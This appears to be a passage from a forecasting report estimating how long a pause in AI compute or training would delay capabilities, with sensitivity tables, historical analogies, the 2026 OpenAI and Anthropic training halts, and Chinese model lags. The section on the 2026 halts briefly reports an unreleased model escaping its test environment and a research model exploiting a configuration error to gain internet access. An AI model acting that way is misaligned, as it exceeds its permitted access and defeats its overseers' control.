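The next table compares the tests for a three-year compute freeze. In the base case, with β = 1 and compute growing again from its frozen level, developers are 29 months behind when the freeze ends, and a capability due five years after the freeze starts arrives 36 months late. Each row changes one part of the base case.

| What changes | Range tested | Delay when the pause ends (months) | Delay to a capability due after 5 years (months) |
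|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the pause | 1 to 5 years | 9–51 | 12–60 |
| Scope | Cap on run size to full halt | 22–36 | 0–36 |
| Compute after the pause | Returns at once to its baseline, or grows from its frozen level | 29 | 1–36 |
| Dependence of algorithms on compute | None to full | 22–29 | 22–36 |
| Research difficulty | β from 0.5 to 3 | 27–32 | 35–36 |
| Algorithms' part of baseline growth | 0.6 to 0.2 OOM a year | 27–31 | 35–36 |

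The length of the pause affects the delay most, but a government chooses the length, so it isn't uncertain in the same way as the other inputs unless the pause might end early. Scope and the recovery of compute have the next largest effects, and either can eliminate the delay to a distant capability. Both depend on the terms of the pause and on how companies use their money, so the text of a proposal is a better guide to them than a growth model. The dependence of algorithms on compute changes the delay to a distant capability by 14 months. Research difficulty and algorithms' share of growth matter least, which helps because they are also the hardest to measure.

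This ranking applies to the base case. If algorithmic progress doesn't depend on compute, its share of baseline growth moves up the ranking, because varying that share then changes the delay from 14 months to 29. Research difficulty drops out of the ranking. An analyst should therefore determine first whether algorithmic progress depends on compute, or do the whole calculation both ways.

The ranking also omits the timing of the pause, because the illustrative baseline has no AI systems doing research. In the AI Futures Model's freeze runs, shifting the freeze by two years changed the delay by about eight years, so timing matters about as much as scope.

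### Reporting an estimate

An estimate like "a three-year pause would delay AI by two years" could describe any of a dozen cells in these tables, so readers can use it only if it comes with enough detail to identify which one.

The report should first state which inputs the pause freezes. The phrase "a pause on frontier training" leaves unclear whether companies may keep buying chips or running experiments, and those two permissions can make the difference between no delay and a three-year delay. The report should also name the inputs that continue, because an analyst who leaves them out has usually made assumptions about them without noticing.

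The report should also define the target capability precisely, including how reliable it must be. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, changing the required reliability alone changed the forecast delay by three years. If the target is far away, the report should state what it assumes about how compute recovers.

The baseline should include its growth rates and a date. Kokotajlo's median forecast for Automated Coder moved by more than a year in the three months before the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update, which is enough to invalidate an estimate for any pause that ends on a fixed date.

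The report should give the delay on the day the pause ends separately from the long-run delay, because the delay on that day is larger than the long-run delay after a cap on run size but smaller after a compute freeze under the research law.

The result should be a range, with the reasons for its width. Testing one input at a time doesn't produce a confidence interval, because it leaves out cases where two inputs are wrong at once and doesn't show how likely each value is. The simulations in *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* avoid both problems by drawing all the parameters at once from probability distributions. An analyst without such distributions can still report the low and high cases and explain why they differ.

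A full report of this section's base case could read as follows. When a three-year freeze on the growth of training and experiment compute ends, developers are 22 to 32 months behind a baseline of 1.0 OOM a year, provided algorithmic research continued during the freeze. The low figure is for the case where algorithms improve without more compute, and the high figure is for the case where ideas get harder to find very quickly. If compute then grows again from its frozen level, a capability due five years after the start of the freeze arrives 22 to 36 months late. If companies install chips during the freeze and are allowed to use them as soon as it ends, that capability arrives within about a month of its original date.

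## Checking an estimate against history and other estimates

Existing estimates of the recovered fraction come from equations, and only a real pause could show that they are wrong. To test an estimate, researchers would need a pre-pause forecast of frontier capabilities, a record of which inputs stopped growing, and capability scores from the end of the pause and from later years.

The later scores would matter most, because the predicted delays diverge after a pause ends. If algorithms improve independently of compute, a one-year freeze on compute growth leaves developers 0.6 years behind on the day it ends, compared with 0.72 years under the research law with β = 1. At the ECI's 14 points a year, that gap is less than 2 points. Two years later the delays are 0.6 and 0.94 years, a gap of almost 5 points. A fair test therefore needs a pause of about a year followed by two years of measurements,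 and no such pause has happened. The indirect evidence comes from other technologies, company halts that lasted weeks, and developers with few chips.

### Other technologies

In late 2023 Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for technologies that had built up an overhang during a pause. He searched several hundred graphs from AI Impacts' 21 case studies of record performance and the Performance Curve Database, whose 135 entries mostly cover production costs and quantities. He looked for a steady trend, a stop, and then rapid growth back to the trend. A case counted only if something outside the technology had caused the stop and better inputs had driven the recovery.

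Land speed records came closest to a full recovery. They rose until 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry. Drivers set no new record until 1947 and made little progress until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get these engines until after 1958. A jet-powered car first took the record in 1963. Over the next two years, speeds climbed almost to the pre-war trend line, which briefly brought the recovered fraction close to one, and then stalled again. Heninger notes that few people spent much on these cars, and that developers of a more important technology might have used jet engines sooner.

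The other candidates didn't fit. Progress in optical cables and particle accelerators stalled and then jumped, but for technical reasons specific to each. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, but Heninger found no data on production costs, and people drank less after the ban than before it. He also points to nuclear power, which was getting cheaper until safety rules tightened. Its advocates say that lighter rules could cut construction costs tenfold, back to the level of the 1960s, but they don't claim that costs would fall to where the old trend would have taken them by now.

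Heninger concluded that overhang is uncommon, and that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a pause. One reason is that governments rarely lift a ban completely. American biologists stopped all recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, and strict guidelines replaced the ban a year later. Investors and skilled staff also leave a field that looks blocked, and staff are slow to return. A pause might also slow progress in the inputs, because AI is a major market for graphics chips and the only one for Google's TPUs, whereas racing cars made up almost none of the market for jet engines.

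Heninger's search of several hundred graphs is weaker evidence than you might expect from its size, because most technologies never faced a stop from outside and their graphs can't show what follows one. Heninger didn't count how many did, so the rate of overhang after such stops is unknown. A commenter similarly argued that overhang is likely after a pause but that pauses are very rare.

The same commenter proposed the naval treaty of the 1920s as an example, since it limited battleships until 1936 while aircraft kept improving. The commenter calculated that the American carrier fleet grew more than eightfold during the Second World War, counting each small escort carrier as 30 per cent of a full-sized one. Heninger found a dataset that seemed to show an overhang for the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but for no other great power. A naval history blogger then convinced him that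 the dataset was unreliable, with some figures wrong by a factor of ten. The blogger also attributed the growth in carriers to the war. If so, the example shows the effect of spending far above its baseline, which could also happen if a government ended an AI pause because of a rival.

Another commenter thought deep learning was the better precedent, because researchers have often beaten earlier results soon after better hardware let them try new algorithms. That supports the idea that people can use new hardware quickly, but it doesn't show how much of the time lost to a pause they would make up, since research never stopped while they waited for the hardware.

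### The halts of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each halted parts of their training in 2026. Several of the halts affected reinforcement learning, in which a developer trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks.

| Developer | What stopped | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for deployment | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
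| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks, disclosed on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | Late September to 1 October |
| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

OpenAI halted training in August after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*), but it continued smaller runs and evaluations (Liu, 2026, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*). OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* dates the restart to 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that Anthropic also had a halt in August. In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Press Trust of India dated this incident to 20 September, and *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security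 overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, so the resulting pause lasted at most 11 days.

The most recent halt is the longest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the start of pre-training for its next model and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its security by January.

By early December 2026 nobody had published a measurement of the delay from any of these halts, and the companies had described it only qualitatively. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the August halt would not affect the next releases but would affect later ones, according to Liu. Amodei wrote that smaller research continued at Anthropic and would offset some but not all of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). This implies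 only that he expects the recovered fraction to be between zero and one.

Some effects could last longer than the halts. UA.News reported that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security and is moving more than 100 other staff. If they stay there after January, research will be slower than on the old baseline. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much compute as the inference it monitors. If all R&D compute had that overhead, the useful part would shrink by 0.08 OOM. On the illustrative baseline, that is a delay of about one month, or a month and a half under the research law, and it would last as long as the monitoring did. The actual delay is shorter because OpenAI doesn't monitor everything.

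Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to develop later ones. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports a METR finding that AI nearly doubles the pace at which Anthropic's models improve. If the company worked without any AI for those 14 days, it would lose about seven days of progress. It still has its previous model, so the real loss must be smaller. By the same reasoning, the wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends would delay progress by at most 30 to 45 days per model.

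Outsiders can't check the baseline for these estimates. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pre-training begin. The prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public, mentions a delay of "more than a month". A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the company probably did postpone something, but its own documents are the only source for how long.

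### Why weeks do not show up in an index

At 14 points a year, the ECI rises by a little over a quarter of a point a week. A two-week halt that stopped all progress would therefore leave the index about half a point lower than it would otherwise have been, and a six-week halt about 1.6 points lower. Epoch AI's score for a single model can change by more than that. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 in the edition that had GPT-6 Astra in the lead, and 166 in October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. A full halt would have to last more than seven weeks to open a gap of 2 points, or about 15 weeks if developers recovered half of the lost progress.

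The index also rises in steps, because Epoch AI can score only models that developers have released. The newsletter writer Zvi reported in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI in November. Both developers had halted some training in August, so the tie doesn't show how much either lost. A developer can also delay a release without pausing training, and a public index would show that as slower progress. Amodei wrote in October, as Tech Trenches recounts, that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead.

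In OpenAI's data on its own research work, the length of task that its AI systems complete 80 per cent of the time grew slowly between June and October, a period that includes both of its halts. Naam uses these figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that forecasts based on benchmarks are too high. The halts can't explain much of the slow growth, since together they lasted only weeks. Growth may have been slow because real research tasks are harder to automate than benchmark tasks.

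Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, may become a finer measure of progress than benchmarks. A lower value is better. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reports that Jakub Pachocki has proposed using it to coordinate a slowdown. OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models, which have finished pre-training but not the later stages, over time, as Zvi notes in *AI #197*. Perplexity should register small gains that a benchmark misses, so a long enough series could show whether the frontier had returned to its trend after a pause in pre-training. Base-model perplexity wouldn't show the effect of a halt like OpenAI's in August, which affected only reinforcement learning. Companies would also have to test their models on the same text for the results to be comparable.

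The later stages also need better measures. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

### Developers with less compute

Some developers have always worked with fewer chips than the leaders, and how far they lag might show how much progress depends on compute. Researchers have measured this lag for Chinese models and for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Mozilla put the open-weight lag at 4.4 months in September (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025 (NDTV, *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*).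 Mantell and Stewart estimate a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

Estimates of how far Chinese models lag differ partly because they rely on different tests. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. Release dates also matter. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from an Epoch AI average of about seven months and adds two months because American companies often keep their best models internal for months before release.

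These lags are short for the difference in compute. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that the top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones, or 1.2 OOM. By the earlier formulas, a follower that gets every new method without having to find it lags by 1.2 OOM divided by the growth rate of effective compute, which is 14 months on the illustrative baseline and 10 months at current central rates. A follower that has to find every method itself, under the research law, lags by 1.2 OOM divided by the growth rate of compute alone, which is 24 months on the baseline and 20 months at current rates. IFP's own figure, from the historical relation between compute and capability, is 13 months. The measured lag is shorter than all five of these figures.

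Most of the difference probably comes from copying. IFP estimates that distillation recovers 6.5 of the 13 months. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes an experiment in which DeepSeek raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent by training it on 800,000 examples written by its most powerful model. Followers also learn which ideas work. Epoch AI's *keeping up with the gpts* describes a small academic team that nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein structures, within seven months of its release, although little about it was public. ChinaTalk adds that frontier companies pay a premium for training data and environments that cost far less a few months later.

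During a worldwide pause, developers would have nobody to copy. Hindustan Times compares the Chinese companies to a water-skier, who may at times move faster than the boat but never overtakes it. So a lag of seven months behind a moving leader doesn't show that a developer with a sixteenth of the compute could make most of the leader's progress alone. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes two gaps. Published lags measure the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level. Once the leader stops, the gap that matters is the forward-looking one, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. If a follower seven months behind moved at half speed without anyone to copy, it would need 14 months to catch up.

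The lags are more useful for a pause by one country. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies held new models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the balance between them might hardly change. A calculation that assumes the rival continues at full speed would then underestimate how much the pause delays the date when anyone first reaches a capability.

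New restrictions may soon provide a better test of IFP's estimate. Anthropic says its defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* in Tom's Hardware reported that the Chinese lag might grow to nine months. A lag that rose towards 13 months while relative compute stayed the same would support the estimate. But the United States has also tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, so compute is changing too.

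### Informal estimates on one scale

Other people have estimated the effects of a pause without a full model of AI progress. Their estimates can be compared by converting each one to the speed of progress under the restriction as a share of the baseline speed. For a pause that ends, this share is also the recovered fraction on the pause's last day. Peter McCluskey's figures come from his blog, Bayesian Investor, where he estimated how a two-year pause would affect share prices.

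| Estimate | Kind | What it restricts | Speed under the restriction | Months lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum guess of quarter speed | Judgement | Growth in hardware | 25% | 9 |
| Forum guess that timelines become 1.3 to 3 times as long | Judgement | World production of processors | 33–77% | 3–8 |
| McCluskey's pause from 2028 | Assumption in a financial model | AI development in data centres above a threshold | 20% | 10 |
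| AI Futures run from 2027 | Model | Growth in compute | About 25% | 9 |
| AI Futures run from 2029 | Model | Growth in compute, shortly before Automated Coder | About 55% | 5 |
| Research law with β = 1, one to three years | Model | Growth in compute | 19–28% | 9–10 |

The first guess is based on the assumption that about half of algorithmic progress depends on larger hardware. The arithmetic used in the AI Futures reconstruction then gives a quarter. The commenter who made the second guess thought that existing chips were enough to produce superhuman AI, and that algorithms would eventually let a single machine do the work of a data centre.

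The two guesses concern almost the same policy but imply very different delays. For a capability four years away, quarter speed means a delay of 12 years, while the second guess means 14 months to eight years. The second commenter also expected the delay to be no more than a few years, which fits a factor of 3 only if the capability is one or two years away.

McCluskey's model takes the slowdown in AI progress as an input and calculates its effect on share prices. He assumes that an international agency restricts powerful data centres from the start of 2028, that this slows AI progress fivefold, and that progress afterwards runs at half its unrestricted rate because some regulation remains. He calls some of his assumptions fairly arbitrary. In the model, share prices fall, including an immediate drop of 56 per cent for semiconductor companies. If that were right, chip makers would have less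 money and less reason to expand, which fits Heninger's argument about demand.

A two-year pause at a fifth of the normal speed allows 0.4 years of progress, so developers are about 19 months behind when it ends. A capability that was due three years after the pause began still needs 2.6 years of progress, which takes 5.2 years at half speed. It arrives 4.2 years late, and the recovered fraction is −1.1. At full speed after the pause, it would have been 1.6 years late. McCluskey also tests rates of 75 and 30 per cent after the pause, which give delays of 2.5 and 7.7 years. Doubling the pause to four years, with half speed afterwards, would add only 1.2 years to the delay.
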